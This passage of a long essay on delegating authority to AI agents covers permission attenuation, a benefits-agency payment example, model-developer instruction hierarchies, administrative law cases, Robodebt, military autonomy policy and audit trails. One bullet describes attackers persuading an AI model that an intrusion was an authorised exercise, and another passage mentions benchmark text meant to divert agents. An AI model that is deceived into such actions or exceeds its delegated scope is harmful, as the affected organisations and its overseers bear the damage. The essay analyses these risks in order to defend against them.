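| Validity in time | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Enforcement at the moment of action | Substantial | Substantial | None |
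| Tamper-resistant records | Partial | Substantial | None |

A service labelled "substantial" can still have gaps. Amazon's, for example, can link every action to the role under which an agent runs, but not to the person the agent is working for. When one agent calls another, the second works under the permissions the deployer gave to its role, rather than a narrower share of what the user delegated. Surapani and colleagues attribute most of the failures to components passing each other credentials without any description of the task.

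The review found no deployment that meets all seven requirements across several organisations. This finding rests on published documents, not audits of working systems. The review also found no documented arrangement between two organisations, so the column for that case describes an invented one. Two of the authors assigned the ratings, and many of their sources are preprints. Still, a vendor that had solved these problems would have good commercial reasons to say so.

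Not every deployer needs all seven at once. The review gives priority to attribution, enforcement and records when one organisation runs one agent with a fixed set of tools and no sub-agents. The benefits agency needs more than these three as soon as its agent hands payments to a sub-agent.

### Forty payments of 90 euros

Attenuation is missing from all three arrangements, but the technology for it exists. Google researchers and their colleagues described one version in 2014, a kind of digital pass called a macaroon. Whoever holds the pass can add a restriction, such as "only this claimant" or "only until noon", and give the restricted copy to somebody else. Cryptography prevents the next holder from removing the restriction. Bucci and Lu warn that if a system can't narrow permissions like this, people may share their credentials, which gives the recipient full authority and makes it hard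 to tell who acted.

Suppose the agency adopts such passes. A caseworker may approve up to 1,000 euros per payment. She lets the agent pay up to 300 at a time, and the agent lets a sub-agent pay up to 100. The limits satisfy the rule of attenuation, since

100 ≤ 300 ≤ 1,000

The sub-agent then sends 40 payments of 90 euros to the same claimant. Each is within the 100-euro limit, but they add up to 3,600 euros. The caseworker would have had to send a single payment of that size to the regional manager. The agency has therefore paid out a sum that its rules reserve for his approval, although nobody's formal authority has increased.

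People can do this too. The caseworker could make four payments of 900 euros, and auditors routinely look for split payments. But she would have to decide to do it four times, while a sub-agent could send 40 payments in seconds just because a faulty error message made it try again.

The agency can prevent this by adding a limit on totals, such as 1,000 euros per claimant per month. Eleven payments of 90 euros come to 990, and the payment system would refuse the twelfth. The two kinds of limit stop different things:

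| What the sub-agent tries to do | Attenuation stops it? | A monthly total of 1,000 euros per claimant stops it? |
|---|---|---|
| Send one payment of 250 euros | Yes | No |
| Send a repayment demand, which nobody delegated to it | Yes | No |
| Give another sub-agent a limit of 150 euros | Yes | No |
| Send 40 payments of 90 euros to one claimant | No | Yes, at the twelfth |
| Send one payment of 90 euros to the wrong claimant | No | No |

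The agency also has to decide which payments to count together when it sets a limit. Forty payments of 90 euros to 40 claimants may be an ordinary morning's work or the result of one misread rule. A limit on the total paid to each claimant would allow all of them, so the agency also needs a limit on the total paid each day. If it sets the daily limit too low, honest claimants will have to wait for their money.

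Totals are harder to pass on than limits on single payments. Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 euros per payment and 1,000 euros in total. It can give five sub-agents the same limit per payment, and no payment will exceed 100 euros. If it also gives each of them a total of 1,000 euros, each grant follows the rule of attenuation, but together the sub-agents can spend 5,000. The agent could instead give each of them a total of 200, though one may then run out while another has money to spare.

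Alternatively, all five sub-agents could draw on one running total. The payment system then has to reserve the money for each payment before sending it. Otherwise, when 100 euros of a 1,000-euro limit remain, two sub-agents could check the balance at the same moment, each find enough for a 90-euro payment, and bring total spending to 1,080 euros.

Bucci and Lu warn that every component in a process can stay within its authority while the process as a whole produces something nobody authorised. Surapani and colleagues address the same danger for information in their requirement about combinations. The danger is much harder to control for information than for money, because sums of money can be added but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much two harmless records reveal together. Of the ten families of technology that Surapani and colleagues reviewed, none more than partially met the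 requirement.

### Intelligent AI Delegation

The limits described so far are fixed numbers that people chose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a method for setting the terms of each delegation according to the task. The method covers delegation from people to agents, between agents, and from agents to people.

On their account, delegation involves more than splitting up a job and handing out the pieces. The delegating party also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes its intentions clear, and establishes some basis for trust. Accountability in Bovens's sense can't pass to software, so somebody behind the receiving agent has to accept it.

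Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task that should affect the terms. For authority, the most useful are how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can reverse the effects, and how easily somebody can check the result. At the benefits agency, they might lead to terms like these:

| Task | Harm from a mistake | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an acknowledgement letter | Low | Yes | Yes | Standing permission, with occasional checks |
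| Calculate a shortfall | Moderate | Yes, until the money goes out | Yes | A sub-agent calculates, and a separate program repeats the sum |
| Send a repayment demand | High | Hardly | Partly | Permission for one demand at a time, after a person approves |
| Decide whether hardship justifies waiving a debt | High | Partly | No | A person decides |

If a result is too hard to check, their method is to divide the task further until somebody can check each piece. This works well for software, where a programmer can write a test for each part, but less well for assessing hardship. The agency can verify a claimant's rent and income separately, but deciding whether they add up to hardship still takes judgement, however finely the task is divided.

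The terms also depend on the agent's record. An agent with little trust would have a cap on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with less interference. Because an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would also use certificates for particular skills and evidence of how the agent works.

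Permission to do a task doesn't have to include permission to delegate it. An agent may be good at reading payslips but a poor judge of which other agents can read them, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate rules about what it may delegate. If it isn't competent to choose a sub-agent, an outside verifier would have to approve the delegation.

For long chains, the proposal borrows from subcontracting. Suppose the agency hires a firm whose agent reads foreign payslips, and that agent sends the Finnish ones to a second firm's agent. If the second agent's mistranslation leads to a wrong payment, the agency holds the first firm liable, and that firm seeks compensation from the second. The first firm must also check the subcontractor's work and send the agency a signed report on it, so the agency relies on a report from a party with an interest in the result. Tomašev and colleagues would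 have a third party certify the first firm's checks.

They would also place "liability firebreaks" along the chain, where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority. Software has no money of its own, so an agent can take on liability only if a company or an insurer has agreed to pay. Too many firebreaks would overload the caseworker with requests for approval.

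Tomašev and colleagues support this proposal with research on human organisations and with existing technology, but they report no experiment that tests the whole framework. Other researchers have tested a few similar components. AgenTRIM, for example, narrows an agent's access to tools at each step, and its developers evaluated it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that include hostile text meant to divert an agent. Such tests show that software can restrict permissions as a task proceeds, but not that agents could run a market with bids, reputations and deposits, or that people would be safer if they did.

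### Whose instructions come first

Delegation also needs an order of precedence, because the agency and the caseworker may give the same agent different instructions. The companies that develop the models have written their own orders of precedence, mainly in OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer", and Anthropic calls it an "operator".

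| Source of an instruction | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the model | Highest: root rules that nobody can override, then system rules | Most trusted, though Claude may refuse seriously unethical requests |
| Deployer | Above the user | Usually more trusted than the user |
| User | Below the deployer | Usually less trusted than the deployer |
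| Documents, web pages and tool results | No authority by default | Information to consider, with no right to command |

Under both documents, the benefits agent would follow the agency's 300-euro limit when a caseworker asks for 900. Both also separate authority from information, so the agent wouldn't treat instructions in a claimant's letter as orders.

The Model Spec and Anthropic's guidance for Claude differ in how firmly they rank the parties giving instructions. The Model Spec assigns each instruction a level, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Anthropic describes its order as a guide to how much trust each party should receive, not a strict hierarchy. A deployer loses trust by giving clearly harmful instructions, and users keep some protections that a deployer can't remove. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they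 can look for help elsewhere. A strict order makes the model's behaviour easier to predict, while a looser one leaves more to the model's judgement when the deployer is doing wrong.

Anthropic's constitution also covers chains of agents. When one Claude model directs others, the others should treat it as their deployer or user, and it should treat their results as information. If an agent without the right to approve something passes on an approval, the recipient should treat it as a report that somebody approved it. This applies attenuation to approvals, since another agent's claim that the caseworker said yes doesn't by itself give a sub-agent permission.

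In the five layers, authority starts with the user, while both companies rank the deployer above her. The two orders are compatible because Surapani and colleagues trace where the authority for an action came from, and the companies tell a model what to do when instructions clash. A user can be the only person entitled to spend the money in her account and still be unable to make a bank's agent ignore the bank's rules.

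### Staying within scope

A developer trains a model to follow a written order of precedence, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. If a model stays within its authority in 99.9 per cent of payments, an agency with 400 payments a day will have a breach about every two and a half days. Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces unauthorised proposals, but they don't count it as enforcement, because a control outside the model has to make the final check.

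How much such a breach matters depends on the external limits on the agent. If the benefits agency's payment system blocks anything above 300 euros, a model that tries to pay 900 does little harm, but the same attempt may succeed if the only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions. External limits protect less well against a model that misuses a permission it has, for example by paying 90 euros to the wrong person.

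### Authority over the agent's design

Somebody writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and sets the limit of 300 euros. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that agents don't remove power from an organisation. They move much of it to whoever controls an agent's objective and the boundaries of its permissions. Shariff, an independent researcher, therefore treats the design of an agent as an exercise of authority that needs oversight like any other. An organisation should find out:

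- who writes or approves the agent's objective;
- who sets the boundaries of what it can do;
- who controls the records it consults to determine whether it has authority.

An engineer at the benefits agency might tell the agent to treat a missing payslip as zero income. That instruction could decide more claims in a week than a regional manager does in a year, yet the engineer would not appear on any chart of the agency's approval limits. Whoever maintains the list of approvers has similar power, because the agent will follow the list even when the list is wrong.

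Shariff's main example is a consumer goods company where the regional commercial director must approve discounts above 10 per cent. A new director has taken over, but the sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor, and the pricing software still lists him as the approver. An agent that relied on the software would turn away the new director, even though company policy authorises her. People had been working around the mismatch for months, but the agent has no way to know about it.

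Shariff proposes detecting such cases with a score for the gap between documented and actual authority, where zero means they match. Investigators would compare decision records with the official rules, map who communicates with whom, and interview staff. Three people would have to confirm a score before anyone used it. A manager from the business would confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer that the evidence is complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk that the proposed use is proportionate.

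Software designers have always had this kind of power, and so did whoever designed the agency's paper forms, because they decided which family circumstances a claimant could mention. But an ordinary program usually changes through a formal release, while someone can change an agent's behaviour by editing a paragraph of plain English. The edit may also affect cases that its writer never considered. This may make the power easier to use without anyone noticing, including the person who uses it.

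Shariff acknowledges that nobody has tested the score or the method of auditing an agent's design. The three confirmations could also become a formality, for the same reasons that reviewers approve payments without reading them. The questions about who controls the agent are useful even without the score, and an agency could answer them in an afternoon.

Surapani and colleagues describe a technical safeguard that could support the answers by tying an agent's credentials to a digital fingerprint of its instructions, model, memory and list of tools. If anyone changed one of these, the credentials would stop working until someone with the right authority renewed them. An engineer could still rewrite the rule about missing payslips, but the agent couldn't pay anyone under the new rule until, say, the head of benefits policy had approved it.

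Applied strictly, this would also halt payments whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake or the agent stored a new note in its memory. The agency would have to allow some minor changes without approval, and whoever decides which changes are minor would hold part of the authority over the agent's design.

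## Public authority: ministries, officials, commanders and machines

The head of benefits policy can approve a change to the agent's rules only if he has that power himself. An official's power has to come from law, whereas a company can give its managers almost any authority over its own money. In a parliamentary system, a statute typically gives a power to a minister, the minister relies on a department or agency, and officials there make nearly all the decisions. If one of those steps lacks a legal basis, a court can set the decision aside, even if it was sensible.

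Under an old legal maxim, someone who holds delegated power may not delegate it again. The legislature gave the power to a particular office-holder, perhaps for their expertise or because they answer to the legislature. A minister who could hand the power to anybody would undo that choice, and a claimant might not know whom to challenge. The maxim is only a presumption, so a statute can permit further delegation, explicitly or by implication. This rule can forbid passing on any authority, whereas attenuation only limits how much each party may pass on.

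### The Carltona principle

The maxim would bring government to a halt if applied strictly, because no minister can personally decide every benefit claim. The English Court of Appeal addressed this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Wartime regulations let the Commissioners of Works, in practice a minister, requisition property, and a senior civil servant used this power to take over a food factory. The owners objected that the minister had never considered their case. Lord Greene answered that ministers have too many functions to perform each one personally, so the official's decision counts in law as the minister's own.

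On this view the minister has delegated nothing, so the maxim doesn't apply. But he answers to Parliament for what his officials do, and for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

A statute can require a minister to decide in person. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the detention order and the law required the Secretary of State to consider it himself. The principle that officials may decide on a minister's behalf covers only the minister's own department, so a private contractor would need some other legal basis. In *Sherwin* (1996), an English court applied the principle to staff of the Benefits Agency because the agency was part of a department.

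The principle probably doesn't cover software. Lord Greene's reasoning assumed a responsible official of suitable rank, and a program has no rank. However, the minister would answer to Parliament for a computer's decisions as he does for an official's, which is a reason to treat them alike. Parliament didn't leave the question to the courts, and the Social Security Act 1998 allows certain decisions to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". An officer is therefore responsible for the computer that makes each automated decision, though that officer may never see the decision.

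### American rules on subdelegation

When an official or agency passes on a power granted by statute, American lawyers call it subdelegation. A general statute lets the President delegate functions to department heads and other Senate-confirmed officials. For agencies, the leading modern case is *United States Telecom Association v FCC* (2004). The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide where telephone companies must share parts of their networks with competitors. A federal appeals court held that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but to outsiders only if Congress allowed it. The court worried that outside decision-makers would make it less clear who was accountable and might pursue their own goals.

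Outsiders may gather facts and give advice, provided the agency doesn't approve it without review. The Supreme Court applied this condition fairly leniently in *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company projects how much money a fund for telephone and internet subsidies will need, and the commission's rules treat the projection as approved unless the commission acts within 14 days. The court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, because the company only advised and the commission kept the power to decide. The 14-day rule is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where silence counts as approval.

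The Constitution also allows only properly appointed officers to exercise significant federal authority. In *United States v Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the director of the patent office, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, must be able to review the final rulings of the office's patent judges, but doesn't have to review every one.

None of these cases concerned AI agents, and an agent doesn't fit neatly into either of the two groups in the 2004 ruling. If agency staff write the agent's rules and can inspect its work, it looks like a tool of the agency's subordinates. If a vendor runs it and won't explain how it reaches its results, the agency may in effect have handed the decision to an outsider.

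### Whether a machine's output is a decision

Even when officials are allowed to use software, a court may have to decide whether its output was an official decision. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, saying it would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. He paid, but the office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An official had typed details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer had produced a letter with terms more generous than the official had decided on.

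In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court held by two to one that the office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then give some outward sign of it. They found that the letter was an outward sign, but that nobody had reached a conclusion. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt when technology has changed how governments decide, and that a decision may involve no human mental input.

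The majority's rule protects public money from misprints, but it harms people who trust official letters. It could also hurt people who want to challenge a machine's output, because an Australian statute on judicial review applies to "decisions". If no person thought about a refusal, the government might argue that there was no decision to review. The facts of *Pintarich* were unusual, though, since nobody had meant the computer to decide anything.

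When Australia's parliament has wanted computers to decide, it has often avoided the problem with a legal fiction. The Migration Act lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions under the minister's control, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. If the program malfunctions, the minister may substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant. Social security law has a similar rule for the secretary, the most senior official in the department.

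These deemed decisions need no mental process, and it is clear who answers for them. The weak point is the phrase "under the minister's control". If a program applies fixed rules, officials can read them and predict the result. But a language model might treat two identical claims differently, and it isn't obvious that a minister controls it in the sense parliament intended.

The European Union's Court of Justice looked at the effect on the person instead. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. EU data protection law generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied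 a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, wouldn't have to. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be.

| Approach | What makes an output a decision | Possible result at the benefits agency |
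|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* | A person's conclusion, and an outward sign of it | A letter that waives a 3,000-euro debt may have no effect if no official chose to waive it |
| Deeming statute | A law that says so, for a program under official control | The waiver counts as the official's own decision |
| SCHUFA | Strong reliance by whoever acts on the output | A fraud score may be a decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it |

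The three approaches serve different purposes, so they could all apply in the same country. *Pintarich* concerns whether the state has committed itself, a deeming statute settles whose decision it was, and *SCHUFA* determines whether the person affected has certain rights. *SCHUFA* matters most in practice to an agency that relies on human approval. If its caseworkers accept 99 per cent of the agent's fraud scores, the rules on automated decisions may still apply to those scores despite the caseworkers' signatures.

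### Robodebt

A statute can deem a computer's decision to be the secretary's, but this gives the secretary no new powers. The Australian government ignored this limit in Robodebt, a scheme that from 2015 to 2019 demanded repayment of supposedly overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

Australian law based most of these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a year. Robodebt spread that total evenly across the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars in each of the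 26 fortnights, so the system records her as having concealed income in 13 of them. She then has to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

Only parliament could have changed the fortnightly rule, and the commission traced how parliament was never asked to. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, designed the scheme. Late in 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, was told in a briefing that the scheme would need legislation. But the proposal that went to the cabinet soon afterwards stated that no legislation was needed, and didn't make clear that the scheme depended on averaging.

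The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. He rejected that finding. It also found that the most senior official at Human Services knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Each level could hold another responsible. The cabinet relied on the minister's proposal, the minister relied on his officials, and the department that ran the scheme treated the cabinet's approval as permission, although a cabinet can't authorise what a statute doesn't allow.

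Tribunal members began ruling in 2017 that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher court, but the government didn't appeal and kept the scheme running. It didn't concede the point until November 2019, in the Federal Court. According to that court's 2021 judgment in a class action, the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The commission calculated that the scheme had cost the government about 565 million dollars more than it saved.

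Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI. Requiring human approval wouldn't have fixed it, because a caseworker who checked and signed every averaged debt would still have had no right to demand the money. More officials in the process might have noticed the absurd results sooner, but many did notice, and their objections had no effect.

Holmes recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation on departmental websites, and access for independent experts to the rules the software applies. These measures would help people discover an unlawful rule. To prevent one, someone at the benefits agency would need to identify the statutory power behind each of the agent's actions before it gets access to the payment system, and would need the authority to stop the project if there is none.

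### Power over AI at different levels of government

Robodebt went wrong within one national government. In a federation, one legislature may also regulate a system that pays out benefits created by another. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for such decisions. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

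Trump's order binds federal officials but can't repeal an Illinois statute. To override it, Congress has to pass a law within its powers, or a court has to find that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress had been reluctant to act, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The order also said that the proposed law should leave states free to regulate their own purchase and use of AI, so a state welfare department would probably still answer to its own legislature for an agent it runs.

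Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the systems that others build on them. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. If a contractor builds the benefits agency's agent on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. National law still determines who is entitled to a benefit.

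When the agent wrongly classifies a claimant, the fault may lie in the model, the instructions or the national rules, and each supervisor may suspect that it is the other's responsibility. The Act partly remedies this by letting a national inspector ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model if she can't complete an investigation without it. This is better than the arrangement between the two Australian departments, but it still depends on the inspector making a request.

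### Human judgment and senior review in Directive 3000.09

Military authority also begins with law and then passes down a chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI in national security, defines that chain as a succession of individuals. Under this definition, a machine can carry out an order but can't be part of the chain.

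The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires designers of both kinds to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

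It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

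An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before the armed forces receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, or commanders want to use the weapon for missions or targets the officials did not approve, the weapon must be reviewed again.

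Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including purely semi-autonomous ones. The exemptions also cover supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided they target objects such as missiles rather than people. The directive doesn't cover cyber operations at all, so it doesn't apply to an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's network.

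Much depends on the word "appropriate", which nobody has defined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a missile defence system and a drone hunting for vehicles in a town need different rules, but it also makes it hard to show that a commander exercised too little judgment. Other militaries use similarly open wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

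The boundary between the two kinds of weapon is also uncertain. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets.

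Official requirements also have limited effect if project teams don't follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. These principles come from a 2021 memo and are separate from the directive's rules on weapons. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a commander can hardly judge when to trust a system that nobody monitors.

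### The directive under revision

The memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. Officials were still revising the 2023 text in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of Washington Post reporting.

The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. Its rule on change authority requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had publicly disagreed about, among other things, the use of the Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. The new rule would keep a supplier from using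 technical control over a model to enforce its own limits once soldiers depend on it. A general has good reason to want that, but the rule also removes one of the few outside parties that could stop a misuse.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste in a letter to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and put the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but if the bill passed, only Congress could change the requirement in law, even though its wording would be almost the same.

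NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts are compatible because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. At UN talks in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a draft rule requiring a person to check AI-identified targets before an attack, Adevărul reports.

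The limits on subdelegation also apply to the military. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which needs authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that, according to an internal memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if there is no new legislation. "Available" here means powers he already holds, so he can't give the project any that only Congress can grant.

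### Mission command

Senior approval of a weapon does not determine how closely a commander should direct it in battle. Many armed forces use mission command, in which superiors set the aim and subordinates choose the means. The Prussians developed it after their defeat by Napoleon. Suppose a captain is ordered to take a hill so that enemy guns there can't fire on a road, but she finds that the guns have moved to the next hill. If she follows the letter of the order, she captures an empty hill. Under mission command, she goes after the guns because she knows the order was meant to protect the road.

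The case for extending mission command to machines rests mainly on speed and communication. A drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed can't ask for instructions, so it has to give up or act on what it already has. Ukraine faced this problem when it attacked Russian airfields in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets, but the drones could adjust their own flight paths and prioritise targets after losing the signal. In a 2019 article in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, McCallum adds that autonomous systems will have to fit into armed forces that already use mission command.

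McCallum also gives much of the case against commanding machines this way in the same article. Mission command depends on mutual trust, which soldiers build through hard training together and a shared stake in the outcome. A commander may be personally liable for what a subordinate does, and McCallum doubts that people will accept that risk for a machine whose behaviour has "different and likely alien motivations". The captain also had to understand why somebody wanted the hill, whereas a machine that has only a description of its target may attack whatever matches it, or pursue the stated aim in a way its commander would have forbidden if he had thought of it. The captain can also refuse an unlawful order and answer to a court for the means she chose. If a machine chooses the means, the superior has to answer for choices he neither made nor foresaw.

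People make terrible mistakes in battle too. Ramos (2026) begins *We Shot the Wrong People* with a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan but still argues for human judgment. Software doesn't get tired or frightened. That is a good reason to use it for narrow tasks that testers can check, but it doesn't show that the software understands a commander's purpose.

McCallum proposes governance, by which he means checking that procedures follow higher orders, that people and machines follow the procedures, and that the whole system achieves what it should. He takes military aviation as a model because it already certifies aircraft and regularly retests their crews. An autonomous system that learns would need both kinds of check, and someone with new authority to approve its training data. These checks could justify trusting a machine in conditions like those of its tests. They help less with the captain's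 second hill, since mission command is most valuable in situations nobody planned for.

A partial version seems easier to defend. A commander could let a drone choose its route, speed and sensors while keeping control over the choice of target and any change of aim. Miller's categories of authority allow this division. The machine would have less freedom than a human subordinate, but the commander would know which choices he had delegated.

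### The gap between a commander's authority and a system's

A commander who reserves a decision on paper may still lose it in practice. Writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Oktenli describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. He argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before the system acts.

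He gives three reasons for the gap:

- A system that acts by default can finish before its supervisor reacts.
- Many small steps, each apparently harmless, can add up to serious harm, so a check on single steps misses it.
- An opponent can persuade a model that a forbidden action is permitted. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, the attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations.

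Oktenli proposes making the commander's authority a condition that the machine can't bypass. A control outside the model, ideally in separate hardware, would check each action. Before a serious action, the system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. The required approval would depend on the stakes, so a drone might move or collect data freely but need a person's consent before a strike near protected civilian buildings.

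The first part of this resembles the external enforcement that Surapani and colleagues recommend for office software, and the argument for it is just as good on a battlefield. But he goes a little too far when he writes that any action finished before a human could intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. A commander who activates a missile defence system for one night, over one stretch of sea, has authorised what it does within those limits, even though she can't stop a single shot and so has no control in the seconds when it fires. If the system fires outside those limits, it acts without her authority as well as without her control.

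Oktenli's rule of aborting without authorisation also suits attack better than defence. If a drone fails to strike a bridge, the commander can usually try again, but if a ship's defences wait for consent that comes two seconds late, the missile hits the ship, and that can't be undone either. The directive exempts many such defences from senior review, and the rule would need a similar exception, with a commander setting the limits in advance.

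An enemy who learns that a weapon stops without permission also has a reason to jam its radio link. For most strikes, the permission requirement is still worth keeping, because a weapon that does nothing is less dangerous than one that attacks the wrong people. But the risk of jamming will put pressure on armed forces to let their weapons proceed when the link fails. Someone in the chain of command will have to decide which weapons may do so. A legislature that wants to make that decision itself will have to do so by statute before the weapons are in use.

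## Audit trails that show who authorised what

A statute or a commander can limit what a machine may do, but people also need a way to check afterwards whether it kept to those limits. An audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions and approvals, lets them reconstruct what happened.

### Log, attribution, provenance and tamper evidence

Suppose a claimant receives a demand to repay 640 euros and denies that she owes anything. The benefits agency's records could help to settle the matter in four ways:

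- A *log* records what happened. The agency sent her the demand at 10:14 on 3 March.
- *Attribution* links that action to the agent that carried it out and the person or body that authorised it.
- *Provenance* is the information that led to the action, such as a particular tax record.
- *Tamper evidence* shows whether anyone has changed the record since.

An agency can have any of these without the others. It might prove that nobody has altered a record since March, even though the record names the wrong caseworker. Bucci and Lu point out that, besides the final action, a record should include the authority the agent relied on, the conditions attached to it, and the point at which somebody or something decided to act. Otherwise an auditor can see that the demand went out but can't tell whether anyone had permitted it.

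### One complete record

In this invented record, the benefits agent prepares the demand, a caseworker approves it, and a sub-agent sends it.

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Tamper evidence |
| Time | 3 March, 10:14:22 UTC | Log |
| Action | Sent a repayment demand | Log |
| Claim and amount | Claim 77-3051, 640 euros | Log |
| Result | Letter system accepted the letter, reference L-9052 | Log |
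| Acting agent | Letters sub-agent, run 9917 | Attribution |
| Version | Model, tool list and instructions (version 31) | Attribution |
| Delegated by | Benefits agent, run 9910: one demand, this claim, 640 euros, valid until noon | Attribution |
| Approved by | Caseworker C-118 at 10:11:05, for this amount and this text | Attribution |
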